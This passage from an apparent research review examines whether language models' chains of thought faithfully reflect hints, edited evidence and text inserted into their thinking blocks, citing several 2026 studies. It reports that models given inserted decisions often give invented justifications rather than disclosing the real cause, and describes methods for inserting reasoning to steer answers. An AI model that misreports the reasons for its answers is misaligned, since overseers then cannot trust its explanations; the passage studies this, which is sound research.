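The researchers measured the indirect effect with the metadata absent, so the result doesn't show how much the reasoning reduced the metadata's influence when the model could read both. Reasoning that slightly lowers the hinted option's probability under the plain prompt might lower it much more, or not at all, when the prompt includes the metadata favoring that option.

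The hinted option tended to start with a low probability, so the new reasoning may only have made a settled answer a little more certain. The contradiction could have caused this by making the model check its work, which would count as suppression. The extra text in the prompt alone could also have caused it by leading to longer or more decisive reasoning. Metadata that names no answer would again help separate these explanations.

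A more serious concern is that the mediation analysis keeps only chains of thought that don't mention the hint. If Qwen tends to mention the metadata when it uses it in its argument, and to leave it out when it solves the question on its own, this selection would discard much of the reasoning that favours the hinted option. The remaining cases could then have a negative average even if the average over all cases was positive.

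How much this matters depends on how many cases the word filter removed. The judge would have removed few, since it found an acknowledgement in only 17 of Qwen's 329 switches to the metadata's answer. But the word filter can remove far more, and with the professor hint on OpenbookQA it removed every case.

The hint and dots tests select cases where the model switched to the hinted option, which should have the opposite effect. This selection favours questions where the reasoning supported the hint or at least didn't prevent the switch. A negative indirect effect would therefore be more surprising in such a sample than in a random sample of questions.

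The measure could also be misleading. Zaman and Srivastava take the hinted option's probability from the model's distribution over every token it could write next, not only the option labels. They track the combined probability of the other options separately. If the labels always held all the probability, a rise in one measure would equal the fall in the other, and comparing the direct effect with the indirect effect would give the same result on both. They report that the indirect effect exceeds the direct effect in more cases when they measure the other options than when they measure the hinted one, so some probability must be moving to or from tokens that are not options.

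Suppose options C and B start with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.85, and the new reasoning lowers them to 0.08 and 0.68 because it makes the model more likely to begin its answer with some other word. The probability of C has fallen by 0.02, which counts as a negative indirect effect, even though the ratio of C to B is unchanged and the reasoning hasn't moved the model from C toward B. Dividing the hinted option's probability by the total for all the options would remove this problem. It is unclear whether the problem affected Qwen, but it could easily produce a small negative effect.

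Finally, the finding rests on one reasoning model and one kind of hint. Qwen-3-32B differs from the other four models in its developer and training data as well as its reasoning training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The phrase "implicit hints" is also broader than the results, since the researchers report no similar reversal for black squares, which are at least as implicit as metadata. Two of the roughly three dozen indirect effects were negative. Both came from the same model and the same hint, on two separate question sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation than if they were scattered. However, a flaw specific to that model and hint would produce the same pattern.

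### Moving hinted reasoning into a plain prompt

The closest thing to an independent check is an experiment in *Thought Branches*, which found an effect in the opposite direction. The experiment tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on exam questions, using a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong answer as a hint. The researchers ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

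They then cut each chain of thought after its first sentence, pasted that sentence under the question without the hint, and had the model continue reasoning and answer 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This measures the indirect effect at each point, which is how much of the hint's influence the text so far carries.

The hinted answer became more likely as the pasted text grew longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. An earlier account of the work, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives the example of a model that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on the plain question but might give it 30% of the time after eight sentences of a thirty-sentence chain of thought. The hint seems to affect many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change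 of mind in these models, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

This result does not contradict the one for Qwen, because the experiment was almost certain to find a positive effect by the end of each chain of thought. It used only reasoning that led to the hinted answer, and the last few sentences of such reasoning usually state or strongly imply that answer. The gradual rise before that point is more informative, though a chain of thought that reached the same wrong answer without any hint might show a similar rise. In addition, Qwen's negative effect occurred with metadata, while its effect with the professor hint was presumably positive, like the one in *Thought Branches*.

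The word counts suggest a simple way to check whether metadata makes Qwen's reasoning more resistant. If it does, Qwen should reconsider more often with the metadata than without it. *Thought Branches* found the opposite pattern for the professor hint.

In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the method with the same DeepSeek model on medical questions. They used two kinds of misleading hint, a bare statement that a certain option was correct and an invented clinical claim that supported that option. They chose 40 chains of thought, 20 for each kind, that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain every four sentences and sampled 30 answers at each cut.

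The effect was again positive, but its timing differed. The probability of the hinted answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning with the invented clinical claim, but only after about 72% of it with the bare statement. Linzmayer and Elhadad conclude that false evidence shapes the reasoning early, while a bare answer has its effect closer to the conclusion. They add that, without matching chains of thought written with no hint, some of the late rise could just reflect when the model normally commits to an answer. Zaman and Srivastava's metadata hint is also a bare answer, so a weak influence on most of the reasoning would be unsurprising, but a late positive effect still differs from a negative one.

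The researchers also ran the test on chains of thought in which the model had resisted the hint without mentioning it. When they pasted this reasoning under the plain question, the hinted answer became less likely as the reasoning went on. The drop came earlier with the clinical claim than with the bare statement.

Once the hint is gone, reasoning that the same model wrote with the same hints can push the answer either way, depending on which chains of thought the researchers select. The falling curves are the closest parallel to the Qwen result, but they come from cases chosen because the model resisted the hint, so they are weak evidence about the hint's average effect. A proper replication would have to start from all of a model's chains of thought for a hint, whether or not they mention it and whatever answer they lead to.

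## Which does a model follow when its reasoning and its prompt support different answers?

In a crossed pairing, the prompt and the reasoning can support different answers, and the model has to give one. Five studies from 2026 created such conflicts and recorded the model's answers. The results show which source the model follows, but because the researchers created the conflicts, they don't show how often a model's reasoning conflicts with its prompt when nobody has altered either.

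Some models repeated a conclusion that the passage in their prompt plainly contradicted, while others recovered from inserted errors almost every time. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers inserted and whether the model could keep reasoning afterwards.

### Old reasoning, new evidence

The question about Jimmy Fallon's birthplace comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, who used questions that a model can answer only by combining facts from two passages. They had a language model propose a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, such as another city, and put it in place of the right answer throughout the passages. They kept a question only if the same model, reading each version separately, gave the answer that version supported. This left 683 questions from the HotpotQA collection and 417 from MuSiQue.

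Each tested model then reasoned once from the original passages and once from the edited ones. The researchers kept only the questions on which each chain of thought stated the answer supported by its own passages and not the answer supported by the other version. They paired each version of the passages with each chain of thought. The passages and the reasoning agree in two of the four pairings and conflict in the other two.

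The models answered in two set-ups, neither of which allowed further reasoning. In "continuation", the prompt held the question and the current passages, the old reasoning was in the model's own thinking block, and the model wrote a short answer as soon as that block closed. In a "separate call", the model received a new request with thinking switched off, containing the question, then the old reasoning as ordinary text, then the current passages.

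When gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, continued its own thinking on HotpotQA, it followed the current passages in 24.0% of conflicts and the old reasoning in 69.4%. In a separate call with the same passages and reasoning, it followed the passages in 78.0%. Google's Gemma4-E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern:

| Model | Question set | Followed the passages: continuation | Followed the passages: separate call | Points of accuracy lost without the reasoning: continuation | Points lost: separate call |
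|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B | HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

The last two columns come from the pairings in which the passages and the reasoning agreed. In these pairings, deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both set-ups, differing by at most 4.7 points. A researcher who only deleted the reasoning would conclude that it mattered about equally in both, and would miss the large difference in what the models did when the passages and the reasoning conflicted.

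Deleting the reasoning lowered accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA because the passages were usually enough to answer the question. In continuation, gpt-oss-20b answered 92.0% of these questions correctly with no reasoning. A faithfulness test based on deletion can therefore find a small loss even if the model follows its reasoning in most cases where the reasoning and the passages disagree.

These results fit the two-by-two design if we treat the edit to the passages as the hint. In continuation on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b gave the edited answer 16.3% of the time when only the passages contained it, and 61.7% of the time when only the reasoning did. In a separate call, the figures were 71.7% and 9.4%. When neither contained it, the rate must have been close to zero, because the model was right more than 96% of the time when both sources agreed. The direct and indirect effects were therefore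 both positive rather than opposed. But which was larger depended on the set-up, so a measured direct or indirect effect may hold only for the way the researcher presented the reasoning.

All six models that Li and colleagues tested in continuation repeated the old conclusion in most conflicts, at rates from 65.6% to 87.0% depending on the model and question set. Increasing model size helped only modestly. On the HotpotQA questions shared by all four sizes of Qwen3, the 4-billion-parameter model followed the passages in 8.7% of conflicts and the 32-billion-parameter model in 21.4%.

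DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that the researchers tested only with a separate call, followed the passages in 58.4% of conflicts. It followed them 77.9% of the time when they gave the true answer and the reasoning gave the invented one, but only 38.9% of the time when the passages gave the invented answer and the reasoning gave the true one. The model's existing knowledge probably favoured the true answer in both cases, and some edited passages may still have implied the original answer in ways that the automatic checks missed. This difference was smaller in the other models, and the gap between continuation and a separate call appeared whichever source gave the true answer.

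Irrelevant passages made the separate call less effective. When the researchers restored the irrelevant passages that normally accompany each HotpotQA question, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence in 45.5% of conflicts, down from 60.1%. It followed the old reasoning slightly more often than the evidence.

The experiment probably overstates how strongly models follow old reasoning in general, because the chains of thought were short and explicit. Qwen3-14B's averaged 68 tokens, gpt-oss-20b ran at its lowest reasoning effort, and the researchers discarded any reasoning that didn't state its answer or that also mentioned the other answer. A chain of thought that is thousands of tokens long and weighs several options might have less influence.

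### How much of the reasoning the answer needs

Li and colleagues also tested which part of the reasoning the answer depends on. They used 2,000 ordinary questions from each collection, with unedited passages, and gave two Qwen3 models different parts of their own reasoning in continuation. The figures are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue |
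|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Final line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| All but the final line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| None | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |

The final line of the chain of thought alone affected the answer nearly as much as the whole chain did. The researchers conclude that the answer depends mainly on the conclusion of the reasoning, which is the part that is wrong when the evidence has changed.

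The larger model, Qwen3-14B, kept about two-thirds of the benefit of its reasoning when the final line was missing, probably because earlier lines already named the answer or the facts that lead to it. Qwen3-4B lost almost all of the benefit on HotpotQA.

In a related test, the researchers replaced the correct answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning with the title of an irrelevant passage. Across four sizes of Qwen3, this made 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers wrong. In 27.5% to 41.8% of cases, the model answered with the inserted title, although the prompt still contained the right evidence. Deleting the step closest to the supporting evidence made only 5.4% to 16.3% of answers wrong. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports a similar result in mathematics after changing only the last sentence of a correct solution.

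### Order, instructions and a second round of reasoning

Continuation and a separate call differ in where the reasoning sits, what the instruction says and whether the reasoning or the evidence comes last. To isolate the effect of order, Li and colleagues kept the separate call but put the evidence passages before the reasoning. On HotpotQA, this reduced how often Gemma4-E4B followed the passages from 74.2% to 37.8%, and how often Qwen3-14B did from 60.1% to 28.8%. Across both question sets, order alone accounted for 60% to 91% of the gap between continuation and a separate call for these models.

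Order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b, whose rate fell only from 78.0% to 70.8% on HotpotQA. Most of its gap must come from the thinking block or the instruction, which the experiment did not separate. When told that the reasoning was their own earlier work, the models followed the passages slightly more often, by 3.2 to 7.7 points.

The researchers then tried two ways of correcting old reasoning in Qwen3-14B. First, they left it in the thinking block and told the model to check each step against the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed. On HotpotQA, the model followed the passages in 12.9% of conflicts, compared with 14.1% without the instruction. Second, they had the model reason again from the current passages, with the old reasoning supplied as notes that might be outdated or wrong. It followed the passages in 86.6% of conflicts, close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original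 reasoning.

The instruction to check had little chance of working. The thinking block ended before the model could add to it, and the model wrote almost no more text than it had without the instruction. The result shows that an instruction alone does not correct the answer, but it is little evidence of how well the model would check its reasoning if it had room to.

Besides changing the amount of reasoning, the second method moved the old text out of the thinking block, labelled it as doubtful and put the passages after it. A separate call had already reached 60.1% by moving the text and changing the order, so fresh reasoning may account for only part of the improvement.

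Old reasoning also made corrections less likely when its mistakes were the model's own. Li and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b reason from irrelevant passages only, which usually led to a wrong answer, and then supplied the relevant ones. They tested 1,578 HotpotQA questions that the model had first answered wrongly both in continuation and in a separate call. Adding the relevant passages while keeping the old reasoning corrected 4.1% of the answers in continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. Replacing the old reasoning with reasoning from the relevant passages corrected about 50% in both.

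### Choosing a move in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on actions. gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a grid drawn in text. At each step the model received the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

The researchers paired the prompt from one step with reasoning from another step where the model had made a different move. They call this whole-chain patching, but they inserted only the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the other chain of thought. The model then had to choose a move immediately.

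Over 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, to the move the inserted reasoning had originally led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made after the prompt. The prompt still had some influence, since at the 90% cut the move from the inserted reasoning had a probability of 0.67 in the mismatched pairs, compared with 0.97 in control pairs where the prompt and the reasoning agreed.

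The result at the 10% cut suggests that reasoning that doesn't yet mention a move can still change the model's choice. In the study's ordinary runs, the model typically first mentioned a possible move about 30% of the way through its reasoning and mostly described the grid before that. A description of the agent's position at a different step may have been enough to change the move.

However, the early figure is hard to reconcile with the ordinary runs, where the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning. Inserted reasoning should not normally predict its move better under the wrong prompt than under the right one. The pairs may have included many steps where the model settled early, or many moves it favours anyway, so the result at the 90% cut is stronger evidence.

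Adding a single sentence to the model's reasoning could also change its move. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence at various points, saying that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested one. When it had a probability of 0.95 or more, the model still switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed the model's choice only 9.6% of the time.

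Instructing the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning had little effect on its moves. Only 5.8% of the chosen moves changed, and only 1.0% changed to the intended move. As in the Qwen3-14B test, the model could not reason again after reading the instruction.

### Inserted decisions and the reasons models give for them

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that text inserted into a model's reasoning usually determined the answer, even though the model kept reasoning after it. They chose 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then began the model's thinking with a decision to leave that item out and let the model write the rest of its reasoning and its answer.

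Half of the inserted decisions gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans, and half gave a plausible one, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. The table shows how often the expected item appeared:

| Model | No inserted text | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

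The extreme reasons cut the rate by 73 to 92 percentage points and the plausible ones by 56 to 93. DeepSeek-R1 resisted the plausible reasons more. The wording could explain this, because the extreme version used "must" in telling the model to avoid the item and ended with a second order in capitals, whereas the plausible version used only "should".

These requests gave the models little reason to reject the inserted text. A list of great scientists has no single correct answer, and the prompt did not require Einstein to be on it. The experiment shows that text in the thinking block can change an answer, but it does not test what happens when the prompt clearly contradicts that text.

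The researchers next asked each model why it had left the item out. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. With extreme reasons, this happened in 5.1% of replies from DeepSeek-R1, 17.9% from Qwen3-235B and 1.0% from Qwen3-8B. With plausible reasons, the rates were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%.

The models often gave an unrelated explanation instead. When asked about Einstein, for example, they answered that they had favoured scientists who worked mainly in the 20th century or had aimed for a range of fields. In one of the few replies that disclosed the reason, the model described an unprofessional and emotional instruction in its private thinking, so it could evidently report the inserted text at least sometimes.

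The rates are low partly because the definition is strict. Hao and colleagues also seem to have asked the question after every run with inserted text, including runs where the item was still on the list. In those runs the question had a false premise, which would have lowered the rate for DeepSeek-R1 in particular.

In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, researchers put the same text about avoiding Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt (standing instructions, usually from a developer) or the thinking block. The model left Lincoln off its list of important presidents every time, so the text had the same effect on the answer whether it was in the prompt or the reasoning. The model acknowledged the text only when it was in the user's message, explaining that the user had told it to leave Lincoln out. In the other two cases, it invented historical criteria to justify the omission.

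### Recovery from altered steps

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found much more resistance. They tested nine reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved. They cut each model's reasoning at one of five points, altered it and let the same model continue.

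Six of the seven alterations affected only the last step before the cut. For example, the researchers added a faulty step, a false mathematical fact, a random paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic. They sampled eight continuations and counted a success if at least five reached the correct answer. Most models succeeded on nearly every problem after most alterations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early alterations generally did more harm than late ones.

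The stronger models still solved most of the logic problems after repeated errors. The researchers added a wrong step up to five times, letting the model write a paragraph between additions. QwQ-32B's accuracy was 99.8% after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

In the published examples, models recover by returning to the question. One problem concerned a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, the model wrote that this was not quite right, restated the problem and set up the correct equation. After a passage about the American Civil War, it wrote that the problem was about a two-digit number and continued solving it. Recovery often made the reasoning much longer. Irrelevant Wikipedia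 text lengthened it by more than 50% for every model, and by about 665% for the smallest.

Von Recum and colleagues think that expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", help the models recover. These expressions generally became more common just after an alteration. The one alteration that made them rarer, a rewording of all the reasoning so far, also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. However, the rewording may have had a different effect partly because it changed the whole text, while the other alterations changed only one step. A judge model also rated 7% of the reworded mathematics reasoning and 8% of the reworded logic reasoning as not fully equivalent to the original.

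In a more direct test, adding "Wait" after the start of an unrelated topic raised the success rate on logic problems by 20.5 points when the reasoning was cut off early, but it added less than three points after most other alterations. Prompting the model to doubt itself therefore seems to help most when it has drifted onto another subject.

### Complete arguments for a wrong answer

The results from *RFEval*, a set of 7,186 questions on seven kinds of task (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), fall between these. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model write a plausible but flawed argument for a specific wrong answer to each question. They placed this argument at the start of the thinking of twelve open-weight reasoning models, which then continued reasoning and answered. They excluded questions where the model's normal reasoning reached the same conclusion as the flawed argument.

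The benchmark measures coherence as well as influence. A model passes on a question if it meets two conditions:

- In both the normal run and the altered one, the reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or the model identifies what was wrong when it changes course.
- The conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its final answer, differs between the two runs.

The models failed in 49.7% of cases, and the researchers classify these failures as unfaithful reasoning. The more common cause was incoherence in the altered run. In a "silent correction," for example, the model reached the right answer without saying what was wrong with the preceding argument.

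A model can fail under the second condition without concealing anything. If it openly identifies the flaw and returns to its usual conclusion, it still fails, because the inserted argument has changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. The 50.3% of cases in which the models passed are more informative here, because in most of them the flawed argument must have changed the conclusion, and the answer changed with it.

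Pass rates ranged from 24.2% for writing code and 28.1% for mathematics to 70.2% for legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error in mathematics or code to finish the work, whereas a legal question may allow several defensible arguments. This would also help explain why von Recum and colleagues saw so much recovery in mathematics.

The models also departed from the flawed argument at different points. gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Magistral-Small often departed from it as soon as their own reasoning began. The Qwen models and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 more often reasoned toward one answer and then gave an explanation or final answer that didn't match. This pattern resembles the planet example, except that here the researchers supplied the start of the reasoning.

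Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training lowered the pass rate for two families of 7-billion-parameter models, from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3. The researchers interpret this as a loss of faithfulness, since such training mostly rewards a correct final answer. But every inserted argument was wrong, so some of the drop could also come from models getting better at rejecting bad arguments.

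Developers of closed models generally do not let outsiders edit the thinking block. When Han and colleagues tried to imitate the test on them through conversation, the models often treated the inserted argument as something the user had said. Hao and colleagues left closed models out for a similar reason, so it is unclear how far these results apply to the most capable systems.

### Why the results differ

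The five studies differ in how much reasoning the researchers replaced, whether the replacement stated an answer and whether the model could reason further:

| Experiment | Inserted text | Did it state an answer? | Could the model reason further? | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, continuation | All of the reasoning from another version of the evidence | Yes | No | Answer followed the old reasoning |
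| Li and colleagues, fresh reasoning | The same text, labelled as doubtful notes | Yes | Yes | Answer followed the current evidence |
| Okcu and colleagues | Part of the reasoning from another step | Sometimes | No | Move followed the inserted reasoning |
| Hao and colleagues | A decision to leave out an item | Yes | Yes | Item disappeared from the list |
| Han and colleagues | A complete argument for a wrong answer | Yes | Yes | Argument changed the conclusion about half the time |
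| Von Recum and colleagues | Usually one altered step | Usually not | Yes | Model recovered |

Whether a model follows its earlier reasoning or its prompt seems to depend heavily on whether it can reason further. The best evidence comes from Qwen3-14B, which followed the current passages in 14.1% of conflicts in continuation but in 86.6% when it could reason again about the same questions. Results for gpt-oss-20b from different studies are consistent with this. It mostly followed old or borrowed reasoning in continuation and in the grid world, where it had to answer at once. On RFEval, where it could continue reasoning, it had one of the lowest pass rates, 32.1%, and often abandoned the flawed argument immediately. This comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differed and because gpt-oss-20b mostly followed the passages in a separate call without any further reasoning.

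Further reasoning helps only if it gives the model a reason to reject the inserted text. A mathematics problem can provide one, because a false step leads to results that don't fit the question. Von Recum and colleagues also made recovery easier by using only problems that the models could already solve. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the request for five great scientists didn't conflict with the inserted decision to omit Einstein, so further reasoning gave the models no obvious reason to put him back.

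Whether the inserted text states an answer matters most when the model must respond immediately. The tests of the final line suggest that the model can then copy a stated answer without working anything out. A single faulty step in the middle of a problem usually doesn't give an answer, so the model still has to derive one and may notice the error while doing so. The grid-world result at the 10% cut may be an exception, because a wrong description of the situation may have been enough.

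None of the five studies varied these three factors independently, so their relative importance is uncertain. An experimenter could start with the edited passages that Li and colleagues used, then vary whether the whole chain of thought or only one step is inserted, whether the inserted text includes its stated answer, and how long the model continues afterward.

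## Can a hint in the prompt push an answer away from the option it favours?

A hint can push an answer away from the option it favours. Blandfort and colleagues tested this by changing only the prompt. Among the hints that significantly changed the answers, about one in six had this reverse effect on one task, one in ten on another and almost none on a third. Most of these cases came from models that wrote no reasoning before answering, so a conflict between the reasoning and the prompt cannot explain them in general.

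### How the audit measures backfire

The researchers put every question to the models in three forms: with no hint, with a hint toward option A, and with the matching hint toward option B. They used three sets of questions:

- In the moral triage task, the model chooses which of two groups to save from death. Each group has one to ten people, and the groups differ in age, gender, wealth, handedness or nationality.
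- BBQ is an existing test of social bias. One question asks whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, although the text doesn't say. The researchers removed the "unknown" answer, so the model had to pick one.
- DailyDilemmas contains everyday choices, such as whether to play an important football match with an injury. Here the hint favours a value, such as courage, and doesn't name an option.

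There were seven kinds of hint. Five were single sentences in the user's message: a survey result, the user's own preference, hearsay, an emotional appeal, and a claim that a helpful assistant would favour the group. The other two were an instruction to play a member of the group and three worked examples in which the answer was always the group.

The audit covered five models: GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers ran each one with reasoning off and at low effort. Llama has no reasoning mode, so they told it to think step by step instead.

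A hint's score is the log-odds of choosing the favoured option with the hint minus the log-odds without it. A negative score means the hint backfired. For example, GPT-5.2 without reasoning saved the old group in 42% of runs when the prompt had no hint, but in 26% when the user said they would prefer to save old people. The log-odds fell from −0.32 to −1.05, a score of −0.72. The paper gives −1.50 for this case, apparently because it averages over individual comparisons, but the sign is the same. The backfire also persisted across ten rewordings of the hint, including one in capitals and one with typing errors.

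Backfire is a negative total effect, which the study does not split into direct and indirect parts. When reasoning was off, answers were limited to 16 tokens, so the hint had no chain of thought to act through and its whole effect was direct. When reasoning was on, the hint could have caused the backfire directly or through the chain of thought.

### How often hints backfired

Hints shifted the models' choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. Repeating the runs without hints moved the results by only 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points. Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% on triage, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas were backfires, in which the hint pushed choices away from the option it favoured.

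The rates varied enormously between models:

| Model | Triage, reasoning off | Triage, reasoning on | BBQ, reasoning off | BBQ, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 26.7% | 72.7% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 30.4% | 11.5% | 8.7% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0% | 6.4% | 4.7% | 2.1% |

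These percentages imply 84 backfires among 475 significant effects on triage, and 67 of the 84 came from models with reasoning switched off. On BBQ they imply 41 backfires, which would be 11.9% of significant effects. The paper's appendix also gives 11.9%, slightly above the headline 10.5%. GPT-5.2 produced 35 of the 41, so backfire on BBQ comes largely from one model, while Grok and Llama contributed a substantial share on triage.

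Chance is unlikely to account for the triage result. There were 700 combinations of model, reasoning setting, hint, direction and type of group. If the hints had no effect, about 18 combinations would still have appeared to backfire at a 5% significance threshold, far fewer than the 84 that did.

Hints on triage backfired most often when they opposed a preference the model already had. In those cases, 26.1% of significant effects went against the hint, compared with 13.1% when the hint agreed with the model's preference and 13.4% when the model had no clear preference. Trying to moderate a biased model with a hint may therefore make it more extreme.

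How often a hint backfired also depended on the kind of hint, but the pattern differed between triage and BBQ. Survey results backfired in 30.9% of significant effects on triage and 1.8% on BBQ, while role-play backfired in 5.0% on triage and 27.8% on BBQ. Only hearsay ranked near the top on both, at 37.5% on triage and 21.2% on BBQ.

On DailyDilemmas, only one combination of model, value and hint backfired significantly. Blandfort and colleagues attribute this to the indirect hints, which name a value and leave the model to work out which option that value supports. The dilemmas also vary a lot, so the average could hide reversals on a few of them. The hint flipped the model's usual answer away from the favoured value in 3.8% of cases where the two already matched, and towards it in 24.7% of cases where they didn't.

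### A backfire need not be opposition

In the example of GPT-5.2 and the old group, a stated preference for the young cut the share of runs that saved the old from 42% to 11%, and a stated preference for the old cut it to 26%. Both hints moved the model toward the young, but the one favouring the old moved it less. GPT-5.2 apparently responded to any stated preference about age by favouring the young, while also leaning somewhat in the direction the user wanted. This seems different from a "backfire", which suggests that the model reacts against what the hint recommends.

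The DeepSeek example from the start of this subject follows the same pattern. The model usually chose the young when the prompt favoured the old, but it also chose them in five of eight trials when the prompt favoured the young. That example is also a single comparison with few trials. Across all comparisons, DeepSeek with reasoning had no significant backfires on triage.

In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, again without reasoning, each hint pushed the answer away from the group it favoured. The model had to choose which group of visa applicants to process first. With no hint, it chose applicants affiliated with a parish council 89% of the time. That share fell to 11% after a note that the office had usually put such applicants first, and was 98% after a note that the office had usually put applicants from an Islamic centre first.

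Just mentioning a group can also shift the answer. The researchers replaced the survey about whom people preferred to save with one about which group listened to more jazz. The irrelevant survey had much less influence in most models, but in GPT-5.2 without reasoning it shifted the log-odds by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.83 for the relevant one. Some of this model's backfires may therefore be reactions to the extra text rather than to the recommendation.

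A model may also infer the wrong rule from a hint. GPT-5.2 without reasoning saved the rich in 15% of runs with no hint, 48% after three examples that favoured the rich, and 40% after three that favoured the poor. In every example, the favoured group was also the smaller one. A model following the rule "save the smaller group" would choose the rich about half the time after either set. The researchers saw this mistake in some reasoning about gender, but did not test whether it explains the wealth result.

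### What models write when a hint backfires

Blandfort and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasoning in the triage runs. They report that when a hint backfired, the reasoning typically included explicit objections about fairness, discrimination or bias. For example, when a hint favoured Americans, a model might save nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans to avoid seeming nationalistic. When choosing between left-handed and right-handed people, models often chose the left-handed to protect a minority, even after a survey that favoured the right-handed.

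Other backfires involved two principles that favoured different groups. Wealth had the highest backfire rate of the five group types, at 26% of significant effects. In the wealth cases, models weighed saving more lives against helping the disadvantaged, and a hint based on one consideration often led them to appeal to the other. With age, they often responded to a hint by choosing the larger group.

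The study does not test whether the objections in the text caused the answers, so the natural conclusion that the model noticed the pressure, objected to it and overcorrected remains unconfirmed. No one added an objection under a prompt without the hint to see whether the answer changed, or removed one to see whether the answer returned to normal.

Most backfires had no written objection to explain them, which is the larger difficulty. Without reasoning, 73% of GPT-5.2's significant effects on BBQ were backfires, as were 75% of those on triage. Switching reasoning on lowered the backfire rate in every model where that rate had been above zero. If written objections were the main cause, one would expect the opposite. The drop does not prove that written reasoning protects against backfire, since switching reasoning on may also change how the model processes the prompt.

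GPT-5.2 produced most of the BBQ backfires with reasoning on and about half of those on triage. The available text for this model is also a summary of its reasoning, so an objection could be more or less prominent there than in the original.

The researchers examined DeepSeek's reasoning for 196 BBQ answers that went against a hint. Only about 5% of these answers rested mainly on avoiding discrimination or resisting influence. In about a third, the model's main reason referred to the hint or other context in the prompt. These cases are weak evidence about backfire, because DeepSeek with reasoning had no significant backfires on BBQ, and it would probably have given many of the 196 answers without the hint.

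### Comparing the stated response with the answers

A separate analysis compared how models said they would treat a hint with how far their answers moved. For each triage comparison, such as six Americans against five Nigerians, the researchers classified up to eight chains of thought by whether the model followed the hint, claimed to ignore it, rejected it, mentioned it without deciding, or did not mention it. They took the most common category for each comparison and measured how far the answers moved toward the favoured group.

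Answers moved comparatively far toward the hint when the reasoning accepted it, but the median change was zero when the reasoning rejected it. Answers therefore usually stayed the same when the chain of thought objected to the hint, so an objection is not enough to predict that the answer will move away from the hint.

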